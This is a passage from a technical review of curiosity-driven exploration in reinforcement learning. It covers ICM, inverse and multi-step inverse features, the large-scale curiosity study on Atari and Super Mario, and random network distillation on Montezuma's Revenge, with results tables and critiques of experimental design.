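The paper also compares ICM with VIME (variational information maximizing exploration), which rewards an agent for what it learns about the environment's dynamics. VIME was combined with TRPO, a policy-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the sparse setting, the average scores at the end of training were 100% for ICM with A3C, 46.1% for VIME with TRPO, 26.0% for TRPO alone and 0% for A3C alone. The median was 27.1% for VIME with TRPO and 0% for both TRPO alone and A3C alone.

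Pathak and colleagues took the figures and settings for VIME and TRPO from a concurrent paper, *EX2* (Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, 2017), rather than running the methods themselves. The published *EX2* gives slightly different averages of 44.3% for VIME and 25.0% for TRPO. The larger problem is that the agents differed. Fu and colleagues used 32 by 32 pixel colour images and a small policy network without the 256-unit memory, and lacking memory is a handicap in a maze. They also describe starting their agent in the room farthest from the vest, which corresponds to Pathak and colleagues' very sparse setting.

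The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap between 46% and 100% comes from the intrinsic reward. It also leaves out Fu and colleagues' new method, which rewards observations that a classifier can easily tell apart from earlier ones. That method averaged 74%, with a median of 95.9%.

### Super Mario without a score

In the remaining experiments, Pathak and colleagues removed the extrinsic reward. In Doom, the agent learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls, and on many occasions it crossed the whole map. The paper illustrates this with three maps of curious agents and two of random agents, but does not report average coverage.

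In *Super Mario Bros.* the agent had 14 actions, each a combination of buttons, and each choice lasted six frames during training. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies, although it received no points for either. This is probably because dying sends Mario back to the start of the level, which the forward model already predicts well, so an agent that survives to see new scenery collects more intrinsic reward.

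The agent got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that fails falls in and dies. ICM can only reward observations that the agent has received, so the agent had no signal that there was more to see on the other side. Count-based bonuses and learning progress have the same limitation.

Pathak and colleagues then tested whether an agent trained on Level 1 could explore other levels better. The table gives the mean distance Mario covered. All training used only the intrinsic reward.

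| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only (1.5 million iterations) | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| New level only, longer training | 455.5 (3.5 million) | 42.2 (5 million) |

The agent had averaged 711 on Level 1. Without further training, it did badly on Level 2, which takes place at night, and much better on Level 3, which has the same daylight as Level 1 but different structures and enemies. So what it had learned depended heavily on how the game looked.

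After training on Level 1 and then Level 2, the agent reached an average distance of 466 on Level 2, against 455.5 for an agent that had trained only on Level 2 and for longer in total. These averages are indistinguishable, given standard errors of 38 and 33, though Pathak and colleagues take the difference as a sign that starting on an easier level helps. Somewhat better evidence is that Mario got beyond a distance of 600 more often with training on Level 1 (43% of the time) than without it (28%).

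On Level 3, further training made the agent worse, and its average fell from 319.3 to 97.5. According to Pathak and colleagues, the agent reached a point it could not get past. It had already learned to predict everything before that point, so it received almost no intrinsic reward and its policy gradually deteriorated. They compare this to boredom. An agent that relies on intrinsic reward can thus lose a useful skill once it has nothing new to predict, unless someone stops the training or saves an earlier policy.

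The skills also carried over in Doom. An agent that had first explored a different map without any extrinsic reward learned the very sparse task faster and reached a higher score than an ICM agent that started from scratch. Pixel prediction failed completely in this test.

### Do the features ignore what the agent cannot affect?

To test whether ICM ignores irrelevant changes, Pathak and colleagues replaced a fixed 40% of the picture with white noise in the sparse Doom setting. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while the pixel-prediction agent, which had solved the same task without noise, mostly struggled.

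This is good evidence that the features can filter out noise, but a fixed patch is an easy case. The noise carries no information about the action, so it doesn't help the inverse model predict the action. The patch is also always in view, so it adds about the same amount to the pixel-prediction error at every step. That can obscure the useful part of the reward, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to go anywhere in particular. A television on a wall can, because the agent sees its noise only when it chooses to stand in front of it.

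More recent work on inverse models supports the filtering claim in a similarly simple setting. Ivashkov and colleagues trained an encoder together with a forward and an inverse model on images of coloured dots, some of which moved according to the action and one of which moved at random. The features varied in as many directions as there were controllable dimensions, and the random dot added none. In their system, however, the forward loss definitely trains the encoder, so it also pushes the encoder to discard a dot whose movement can't be predicted. The inverse loss alone only makes the encoder keep information that helps infer the action, and doesn't penalise it for keeping other information too.

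Noise that the agent triggers itself is a much harder case. Suppose one action changes the channel on a television, and each channel shows a random pattern. The inverse model can detect this action most easily from the change in pattern. If the encoder sees one frame at a time, its features must contain something about each pattern, or the inverse model could not tell the two apart. The forward model can't predict the next pattern, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for changing the channel. An encoder that sees several frames at once could encode only the fact that the pattern changed, which is predictable from the action, but the inverse loss is no lower for this solution than for one that keeps the patterns.

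Burda and colleagues confirmed the weakness in a maze with a television that the agent could control, and *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) notes it too.

Savinov and colleagues found a natural example in DMLab, a 3D simulator that generated a new maze for every episode. One of the nine standard actions fired a weapon, and their ICM agent learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, apparently because the shots produced images that were hard to predict. Without extrinsic reward, ICM scored 72 on a measure of the area covered. PPO with no intrinsic reward either, which therefore acted more or less at random, scored 191. ICM's coverage rose at first during training, then declined.

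Even without the firing action, ICM scored 87, compared with 217 for plain PPO, so firing did not fully explain ICM's poor performance. After watching videos, Savinov and colleagues suspected that the agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the whole view. The agent controls these changes, so an inverse model should learn to represent them.

They also put noise in the lower right quarter of the agent's view. The noise changed at every step in one version, and only when the agent used a special action in another. The table shows the average extrinsic reward over 30 seeds, with each visit to the goal worth 10 points.

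| Noise | Easier maze: PPO | Easier maze: ICM | Harder maze: PPO | Harder maze: ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Changes at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Changes when triggered | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

In the easier maze, plain PPO lost more than half its reward, so the noise evidently made the image harder for the policy itself to use. The harder maze is more informative about curiosity because noise that changed at every step had no effect on plain PPO there. The same noise cut ICM's average from 11.2 to 6.0, even though inverse features should ignore this kind of noise. With triggered noise, ICM's average was only slightly lower, at 5.7.

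This result conflicts with the test in Doom, and the settings may explain part of the difference. For Doom, Savinov and colleagues list a ratio of forward to inverse loss of 0.2, the same as Pathak and colleagues' β. For DMLab, they chose 0.96 by tuning on the easier, noise-free maze. If this is also β, the inverse loss had only 4% of the weight, and the features may have had little to do with the agent's actions. The DMLab mazes also changed in every episode, whereas the Doom maze was always the same. A perfect score in one fixed maze was too little evidence to claim that ICM generally ignores uncontrollable noise.

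### What one-step inverse features leave out

The inverse loss can also leave too much out of the features. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to represent things that affect the agent even if it can't control them. But a network can usually infer from two successive frames whether the agent stepped left or right without representing an approaching car. The features need to include the car only once it changes what the action does, for instance by blocking the way. The policy has its own encoder, so it can still respond to the car, but the car's movements may produce no intrinsic reward.

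Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, show that an inverse model can even be perfect while its features confuse different places. Their example is a ring of six states. Think of them as rooms, numbered 1 to 6, and let the agent step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay where it is. (Staying is an addition to their example, for a reason that comes up below.) Now let the encoder give opposite rooms the same features:

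- A for rooms 1 and 4
- B for rooms 2 and 5
- C for rooms 3 and 6

A clockwise step always leads from A to B, from B to C or from C to A. An anticlockwise step does the reverse, and staying leaves the letter unchanged. The inverse model can therefore infer every action from the letters without error, so separating rooms 1 and 4 would not lower the inverse loss.

Suppose an exploring agent has walked from room 1 to room 4 often enough for the forward model to learn the three clockwise transitions. If the encoder gives rooms 5 and 6 the features B and C, the forward model will predict those features correctly on the agent's first visit, so the agent will receive no reward for entering these rooms.

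Lamb and colleagues found the same kind of confusion with a real robot arm that moved among nine positions on a grid. They recorded 14,000 random moves while a video played on a large screen, toy birds bobbed and coloured lights flashed in the background. They tested how accurately another network could predict the arm's position from the learned features. Accuracy was 21% with features from an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct the picture, and 87% with one-step inverse features. The inverse features excluded the background but tended to merge positions in the middle row of the grid.

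### Multi-step inverse models

Lamb and colleagues address this problem by predicting an action from observations that are further apart. Their multi-step inverse model takes the current observation, the observation k steps later and the number k, and predicts the first action the agent took. They also limit how much information the features can hold, so the encoder has to drop whatever doesn't help with this prediction.

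Suppose an agent in the ring starts in room 1 and makes three random moves. Seven sequences of moves bring it back to room 1, and three of them begin with staying, so if it ends there, the probability that its first action was to stay is 3/7. It can reach room 4 only by moving clockwise three times or anticlockwise three times, so if it ends there, its first action can't have been to stay. An encoder that doesn't distinguish the two rooms hides this difference and makes predictions of the first action worse, so training separates them.

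On the robot arm, the multi-step features gave the position with 99.8% accuracy. Lamb and colleagues also tested an agent in a simulated maze alongside eight other mazes, where other agents moved at random. The agent used their features to count visits and plan routes to rarely visited states. It found all 68 states in its maze within 25,000 steps, while agents that used three other kinds of features found between 20 and 25. The comparison did not include one-step inverse features.

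Lamb and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the information needed for control, but only under strict conditions. The part of the environment that the agent controls must be deterministic, and the number of steps between any two states must be limited. The policy that collects the data must ignore the distractions and visit everything. An agent in a sparse-reward task needs an intrinsic reward because it can't yet visit everything, so this last condition is a problem for curiosity.

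The proof also requires that the agent can be in any reachable state after any number of steps. The original ring, without the option of staying, violates this because each move takes the agent from an odd-numbered room to an even-numbered one or back. A multi-step model can then infer everything it needs about the first action from k and the letters A, B and C, so training does not require it to separate opposite rooms either. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) examines cases in which the multi-step objective fails and adds a forward model in the learned feature space to correct them. Even that would not separate opposite rooms in the original ring, because the three letters already predict one another perfectly.

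## Curiosity without any task reward in 54 environments

Pathak and colleagues had tested ICM without extrinsic reward in only two games. In 2018, Burda, Pathak and colleagues extended the test to 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of Pong in which the agent controls both paddles, a juggling task, a walking robot and two 3D mazes. The agents trained on prediction error alone, except in the mazes, where they also earned a reward for reaching the goal. The researchers used the game's score only to evaluate the agents.

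As in ICM, the intrinsic reward was the forward model's squared error in predicting the features of the next observation. Burda and colleagues varied the features to find out how much the choice matters.

### Four feature spaces

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" proposes three criteria for good features. Compact features have few dimensions and leave out irrelevant detail, which makes them easier to predict. Sufficient features contain everything important, because the agent gets no reward for exploring something its features omit. Stable features stay the same for the same observation throughout training. The intrinsic reward already changes as the forward model learns, but if the features change too, the model has to relearn transitions it could already predict, and a familiar room can become rewarding again.

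The study compared four feature spaces:

- **Pixels:** the forward model predicts the observation itself. Nothing is lost, but an observation of four greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, contains 28,224 numbers.
- **Random features:** a convolutional network with random weights, which never trains, converts the observation into 512 numbers. RND later used such a network in a different way, as the target that a second network has to copy.
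- **Variational autoencoder (VAE):** a type of autoencoder compresses each observation into a short vector, which keeps most of the content, possibly including noise.
- **Inverse-dynamics features:** the encoder learns by helping an inverse model infer the agent's actions, as in ICM.

| Feature space | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | no | yes | yes |
| Random features | maybe | maybe | yes |
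| VAE | yes | yes | no |
| Inverse-dynamics features | yes | maybe | no |

No feature space is certain to meet all three criteria. Training the VAE or the inverse model in advance and freezing it would make its features stable, but this requires images from the whole game, and an agent that acts at random collects them only from near the start.

Burda and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, usually on 128 parallel copies of the game, and averaged most results over three seeds. They also divided the rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sum, which kept the scale of the rewards from drifting too much as the forward model improved.

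### What the end of an episode gives away

Most reinforcement learning algorithms stop adding up rewards when an episode ends, which gives the agent information about the task even if it never sees the score. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its return is 9.6 if the episode ends after 10 steps, 63 if it ends after 100, and 100 if it never ends, so it learns to stay alive. An agent rewarded for prediction error, which can't be negative, has the same incentive even if it is learning nothing about its environment.

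In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and loses a life by missing the ball. An agent that learns only to survive has to keep hitting the ball, which knocks out bricks and scores points. Burda and colleagues report that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 for dying is enough for a high score in some games, including Breakout. A constant negative reward would teach the agent to die quickly.

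The same effect appears in robot control. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined a method that trains a classifier to recognise expert behaviour and rewards an agent for resembling the expert. They left the classifier untrained, so that it gave every action a probability of 0.5 and the agent a constant reward of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. With this reward, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls still reached about a third of the expert's score. Without such a control, researchers can easily credit curiosity with a score that an agent could reach through the incentive to survive alone. For this reason, *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) included a control agent that received a small constant reward and kept the end-of-episode signal when it compared its own method with the curious agents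 on 47 Atari games.

Signals about lost lives cause a related problem. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommended ending episodes only when the game is over and not using the loss of a life as a signal. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested agents with and without this signal and concluded that their scores are not comparable.

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, so their algorithm treated death as an ordinary step leading to the first screen of a new game and kept adding up rewards. A constant reward of 1 therefore gives a return of 100 whether or not the agent dies.

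As in Super Mario, a curious agent may still avoid dying, because the start of the game is familiar. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent earns 1 per step in new territory, but only 0.1 per step for the first 50 steps after a restart. Dying then reduces its return from 100 to about 64. Burda and colleagues gave this explanation for why their agents avoided death. The correction removes the reward for merely surviving, but death still reduces the agent's return by sending it back to the start. In a game that continued from the place where the player died, a curious agent would have much less reason to avoid dying.

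### Scores in the Atari games

Burda and colleagues first compared all four feature spaces on eight Atari games and Super Mario. Pixel prediction did badly in every game. VAE features did no better than random or inverse features, and training with them was somewhat unstable, so the researchers tested only random and inverse features on the full set of 48 Atari games.

The curious agent scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the games with inverse features and in 70% with random features. It scored higher with inverse features than with random features in 55% of the games. For the comparison with a random agent, the appendix gives figures of about 71% and 67%, respectively, which apply to most of training.

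The advantage over random play is clearly more than luck. If curiosity made no difference, a result as good as 36 games out of 48 would occur less than one time in a thousand. But random play is a low standard, and the curious agents could do worse than random in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The difference between the two feature spaces is much less certain. The 55% for inverse features is about 26 games out of 48, and if the two methods were equally good, inverse features would have a lead at least that large about one time in three.

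An untrained network does surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues attribute this to the stability of random features and to the simplicity of Atari graphics, which lets a random network preserve enough information. They expected learned features to matter more in visually complex environments.

Atari games also suit prediction error because they are fully deterministic unless the experimenter adds randomness, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* points out. Without added randomness, they have no aleatoric uncertainty, although some events may still be unpredictable from the last four frames. Burda and colleagues saw no agent get trapped by randomness in the games.

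They also combined curiosity with the score in five Atari games where rewards are sparse. The average score was higher with curiosity in four of the five, but they did not consider the differences large. In Venture, for example, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which means that only one of the three runs scored.

### More copies of Mario, and new levels

The ICM agent of Pathak and colleagues got stuck at a pit in the first level of Super Mario. Burda and colleagues' agent, which used PPO and about 100 times as much training, passed several levels. When they increased the number of parallel games from 128 to 2,048, it reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

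The graph plots the two runs against the number of updates to the network. The agent with 16 times as many parallel games has played about 16 times as much by the same update. The comparison shows that a curious agent can make good use of much more experience, but it can't show that large batches use experience more efficiently, and Burda and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Burda and colleagues also tested whether curiosity in one level prepares an agent for another. They trained agents on Level 1-1, then on Level 1-2 or Level 1-3, with no extrinsic reward at any point, and compared them with agents that started from scratch on the new level. They describe Level 1-2 as a daylight level like 1-1 and Level 1-3 as a night level, which is the reverse of what Pathak and colleagues reported. Earlier training helped with both random and inverse features between the two daylight levels. From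 day to night, it helped less with inverse features and did not help with random features.

One possible reason is that a new background colour can change all 512 random features at once. The forward model would then make large errors everywhere on the new level, so the intrinsic reward would do little to guide the agent. Features learned by an inverse model only have to capture what reveals the action, so they may depend less on the background. However, the policy also has to cope with the new colours, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Burda and colleagues tested only two pairs of levels and call for more tests.

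### Juggling and walking from pixels

The two robot tasks are the only ones in the study that originally had continuous actions. In the juggling task, the agent saw only camera images and moved one paddle to hit two balls. Burda and colleagues divided the actions into bins, so the policy chose among just 25 combinations. With image input and discrete actions, the task has the same form as an Atari game, where the joystick and button allow up to 18 actions. The result therefore provides little evidence about curiosity in agents that output real numbers.

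They measured success by counting how often the balls bounced. The agent learned from pixels to intercept and strike balls that came near it, without being rewarded for doing so. But bounces are a poor measure of exploration, because an agent could raise the count by repeating one reliable stroke without trying anything new. Bouncing balls are also hard to predict, because a small error in the estimated angle grows with every collision. The agent may have kept hitting them because the forward model never learned to predict the result, which would make the balls a little like a noisy television.

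The other robot was a simulated ant on a track, again with camera images as input and actions divided into bins. The environment's own reward measures progress along the track, but a curious ant may walk in any direction, so a low reward would not imply poor exploration. Burda and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and reported no measure of exploration for the task. They concluded that walking-like behaviour had emerged and referred readers to their videos. Videos can show coordinated steps, but not how much ground the ant covered or how consistently it learned to walk across seeds. Recording the ant's position and counting the places it visited would have shown both.

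Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, used this kind of measure, the share of reachable maze cells that an ant with eight joints visited without extrinsic reward. The agent received images of 64 by 64 pixels and used continuous actions. All methods used the same base agent, DreamerV2, which trains its policy on short imagined sequences from a learned model of the environment. Over five seeds, ICM reached coverage similar to that of a disagreement reward, which is based on the variance among several models' predictions, but the paper's new method was faster. This is better evidence that prediction error can teach an ant to walk and explore from pixels. It can't confirm the 2018 result, because the base agent, the form of the actions and the environment all differ.

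### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy-TV thought experiment in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned an extrinsic reward of 1, in addition to the intrinsic reward at each step. Without a television, agents with random or inverse features typically learned to reach the goal every time.

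The experimenters then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features. Inverse features helped little, as expected when the agent itself triggers the noise.

Yet in some of the longer runs, the agent eventually reached the goal consistently, so the television was a strong distraction but not an insurmountable one. Burda and colleagues do not explain why these runs recovered. The agent may have reached the goal by chance often enough to learn from the extrinsic reward, which an agent without any task reward could not do. The experiment also does not show how the agents would have coped with a television that changed channels by itself.

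The later ant experiment also removed the extrinsic reward. Joseph and colleagues randomly changed the colours of the maze walls whenever one dimension of the ant's action exceeded a threshold. ICM's coverage then stayed at or near its initial level, so noise that the agent controls can stop exploration almost completely when curiosity is the only reward. The agent rewarded for disagreement still explored, though less than without the noise.

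### What a game score measures

An agent trained only on curiosity may score well because curiosity teaches generally useful skills, or because success in a game usually leads to something new. Burda and colleagues favour the second explanation for their results. Designers usually place new scenery behind each success and send a failing player back to something familiar. In Super Mario, the player finds new places mostly by advancing through the levels, so seeking novelty is nearly the same as pursuing the game's objective. In Breakout, each brick the ball hits leaves a new pattern of bricks.

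The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the game's objective. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, two members of the group describe an agent that became better at Bowling than agents trained on a simplified version of the score. They suspect that it was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. In ordinary Pong, the agent learned to control the ball but tried to prolong the game rather than win. Its episodes got longer while its score levelled off. When it controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game software began cycling through background colours and stopped responding.

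In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured each agent's score separately from the variety of screens it saw. They reduced each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels and calculated the entropy of the screens that each agent saw during 100 million frames. Entropy is higher when an agent sees more distinct screens and divides its time more evenly among them. The table compares a random agent, an ICM agent without extrinsic reward, and a PPO agent trained on the score alone.

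| Game | Score per step: random | ICM | PPO | Entropy: random | ICM | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.058 | 7.9 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.764 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 12.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 7.2 |

In Breakout, the curious agent saw the most varied screens and also scored more than the agent trained on the score. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the entropy of the curious agent's screens was 4.2 higher than the random agent's, which corresponds to about 70 times as many equally frequent screens. Its score was only 16% higher. Judged by score alone, curiosity would seem to have achieved almost nothing in Seaquest.

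Across 26 combinations of agent and environment, including some in the 3D game Minecraft, the correlation between entropy and task reward was 0.54. Entropy correlated more strongly, at 0.89, with the overlap between the screens an agent saw and those human players saw. Matusch and colleagues think this suggests that intrinsic rewards capture aspects of human play that the score does not measure. But part of the correlation may come from the method, because both quantities depend on how many different reduced screens an agent reached. Variety is also an imperfect measure of exploration, because an agent that kept switching channels on a noisy television would see many different screens too.

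## Random network distillation and Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND) later in 2018. Like the random features in the large-scale study, it relies on a network whose random weights never change. A second network receives the same screen and learns to reproduce the random network's output, so neither network predicts the future. Training one network to copy another is usually called "distillation".

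Burda and colleagues wanted a bonus that avoids the noisy-TV problem and takes little compute even when hundreds of copies of a game run in parallel. Learning progress addresses the noisy-TV problem, but they thought it required too much compute at that scale. They did most of their tests on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys, opens doors and avoids skulls and laser gates.

The main obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge is making progress after the early rewards. Even a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Several agents without any special exploration method had reached an average score of about 2,500.

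### How RND computes its reward

The random network is the target, f, and the trained one is the predictor, f̂. Each converts a screen x into a vector of the same length, and the error is the squared distance between the two vectors:

error(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

This number is both the predictor's training loss and the agent's intrinsic reward. Gradient descent makes it smaller on screens the agent has seen, while the policy learns to reach screens where it is still large. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the target's output for a new room were (1.0, −0.5). A predictor that outputs (0.4, 0.3) has an error of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If training brings its output to (0.9, −0.4), the error, and therefore the reward, drops to 0.02.

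The full procedure is:

1. The agent acts at random for a short time, and the program records the mean and standard deviation of every pixel.
2. The policy plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel games. For every new screen, the program computes the error.
3. The program divides these errors by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns.
4. PPO updates the policy with the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, and gradient descent updates the predictor. The target never changes.
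5. The procedure repeats from step 2.

Before passing a screen to the target or the predictor, the program whitens it by subtracting each pixel's running mean and dividing by the pixel's running standard deviation, then clips the result to between −5 and 5. If a background pixel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and an object changes it to 110, the whitened value is 25, which the program clips to 5. The same change to a flickering pixel with the same mean and a standard deviation of 50 gives only 2.

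Whitening matters more here than for most networks because the target's weights are frozen and can't adapt to the scale of the input. If the input is badly scaled, the target may output nearly the same vector for every screen, and the predictor's error would then be a poor measure of novelty. The target and predictor receive a single whitened frame, while the policy receives the last four frames unwhitened, with pixel values divided by 255.

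The large-scale study already used the division in step 3. Dividing lets the same settings work in different games and does not change which of two screens gives the larger reward at a given moment.

Burda and colleagues also limit how fast the predictor learns. It trains on all the screens when there are 32 parallel games, on a random quarter of them when there are 128, and on about 3% when there are 1,024. Without this limit, adding games would make the bonus disappear faster, perhaps before the policy had learned to reach the places that earned it.

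### Four sources of prediction error

The argument for RND rests on a list of reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- **Too little data:** the predictor has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- **Randomness:** the correct answer varies even when the input is the same. This is aleatoric uncertainty.
- **An unsuitable model:** the input lacks necessary information, or the model is too simple to represent the answer.
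- **Imperfect training:** a good enough model exists, but gradient descent fails to find it.

A forward model's prediction errors can come from a lack of data, randomness in what it predicts, an unsuitable model or imperfect training. Only a lack of data is a reason to explore. RND rules out randomness because its target always gives the same output for the same screen. The designer can also rule out an unsuitable model by choosing a predictor that can represent the target exactly, but imperfect training can still cause errors.

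The method would also fail if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible input, because it would then have no error on new rooms. To check for this, Burda and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the share of that digit but not the total number of images. The zeros represented familiar states and the other digit a rarely visited one. The error on unseen images of the other digit fell steadily as its number of training examples rose, so ordinary training on zeros did not teach the predictors to copy the target perfectly on other digits.

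The test shows that the error can act somewhat like a visit count when the classes are easy to tell apart. For the game, the paper plots the bonus over one episode in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The torch produced the largest spike. Smaller ones came when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle. The spikes match events that a person would call unusual, though one episode is only an illustration.

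A deterministic target does not stop noise from producing new screens, so OpenAI's post about the method goes too far in calling RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) tested RND in small mazes where every piece of wall changed colour at random at each step. Without extrinsic reward, the agent learned not to walk into walls, which would have ended the episode, but it did not explore. It could see a new colour pattern every time by stepping back and forth between two squares. The target has a single correct output for each pattern, but the predictor has never trained on that pattern, so the noise keeps creating the kind of error that RND is meant to reward.

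### Separate returns for exploration and score

Burda and colleagues combined RND with PPO, which trains a value function alongside the policy. The value function estimates the return from the current observation, and PPO shifts the policy towards actions that turn out better than estimated. Burda and colleagues wanted the two rewards to follow different rules when a game ends.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lets the intrinsic return continue past the end of the game, as the large-scale study did. If the return stopped at "game over", an agent that failed a jump towards a possible secret room would lose the intrinsic reward for all the novelty it could still find, and it would learn to be too cautious.

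The extrinsic return has to stop at the end of the game. If it continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

Because a return is a sum of rewards, it splits into an extrinsic and an intrinsic part. The value network therefore has two outputs, called value heads, one for each part:

V = V_extrinsic + V_intrinsic

Each head learns from its own stream of rewards, with its own discount factor and rule for the end of a game. The policy update then adds the two streams, weighting the extrinsic one by 2 and the intrinsic one by 1. The program also clips every extrinsic reward to at most 1, so small and large prizes count equally.

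Burda and colleagues tested these choices separately in Montezuma's Revenge:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic return continues past "game over", no extrinsic reward | more rooms and higher scores |
| The same change with extrinsic reward | more rooms, but similar average scores |
| Two value heads instead of one, both returns stopping at "game over" | no benefit; one head did slightly better |
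| Extrinsic discount factor raised from 0.99 to 0.999 | much higher scores |
| Intrinsic discount factor also raised to 0.999 | lower scores |

Contrary to what the researchers had expected, using a separate head for each reward does not help by itself. The other changes require it, though, because one head can't apply two discount factors or two rules for the end of a game.

The large effect of the extrinsic discount factor makes sense for this game, because a reward 350 steps away keeps 70% of its value at 0.999, compared with 3% at 0.99. It is less clear why raising the intrinsic discount factor to 0.999 hurt performance when Burda and colleagues combined the two rewards, and they do not explain it. The same change had helped the agent find more rooms when it received no extrinsic reward.

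Even without extrinsic reward, the RND agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level, and one run found 21. With the best settings, four of five runs scored 6,700 in at least one episode. The average score was lower because the agent was no longer rewarded for picking up a key once the result was familiar.

### Results in six Atari games

Burda and colleagues compared RND with plain PPO and with a bonus based on a forward model, in six games where rewards are hard to find. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The table gives the average score at the end of training.

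| Game | RND | PPO alone | Forward-model bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND clearly outperformed plain PPO in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. It did not consistently beat PPO in Gravitar, and the two were about equal in Solaris. None of the three agents found a positive reward in Pitfall. In Private Eye, RND scored far higher than PPO, but below the 15,806 that an earlier agent with a count-based bonus reached, and at only an eighth of the human average.

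In Venture, unlike in Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model bonus did nearly as well as RND. Plain PPO scored nothing, so an agent in Venture needs some reward for novelty.

According to OpenAI, RND was the first method to exceed the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the emulator's memory, although OpenAI notes in a footnote that a concurrent paper also did so by a smaller margin. The previous best average score under those conditions was about 3,700. RND achieved its result with sticky actions, which make the emulator sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of button presses.

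Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus based on an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the current screen, to test whether the random target mattered. This task has a deterministic answer too, but the autoencoder may be unable to represent every screen exactly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the autoencoder bonus did better than plain PPO but worse than RND. Avoiding predictions about the future thus seems to explain only part of RND's advantage over the forward model.

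### Why the forward model got stuck between two rooms

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did worse with the forward-model bonus than with no bonus. Burda and colleagues watched the trained agent and found it moving back and forth between two rooms. This behavior was due to sticky actions, which means that the emulator repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25. When the agent is about to cross into the next room, a repeated action can determine whether the next screen shows the old room or the new one.

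A simplified calculation shows why this is so rewarding. Suppose the agent crosses with probability 0.75 and stays with probability 0.25, and let d be the distance between the features of the two possible screens. The best prediction is a weighted average of the two, and its expected squared error is

0.75 × 0.25 × d² ≈ 0.19d²

In the middle of a room, the two possible screens differ only in the position of a small figure, so d is small. At a doorway the whole screen changes, so d is large, and training cannot reduce the error. The doorway therefore attracts the agent as a noisy television would. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall. RND avoids this problem because its predictor receives the new screen as input and does not have to predict which room comes next.

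The forward model in this comparison predicted random features rather than ICM's inverse features, so ICM itself was not tested. Everything else, including the two value heads and the normalisation, was the same as for RND, which makes the comparison of prediction tasks fair. Burda and colleagues chose random features because they had worked about as well as any others in the large-scale study. But that study had found no agent trapped by randomness in Atari games, so it could not show whether the feature spaces are equally vulnerable to sticky actions. Inverse features would probably have had the same problem, since the agent's own movement triggers the change of room, but the experiment can't confirm this.

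### More parallel games and different seeds

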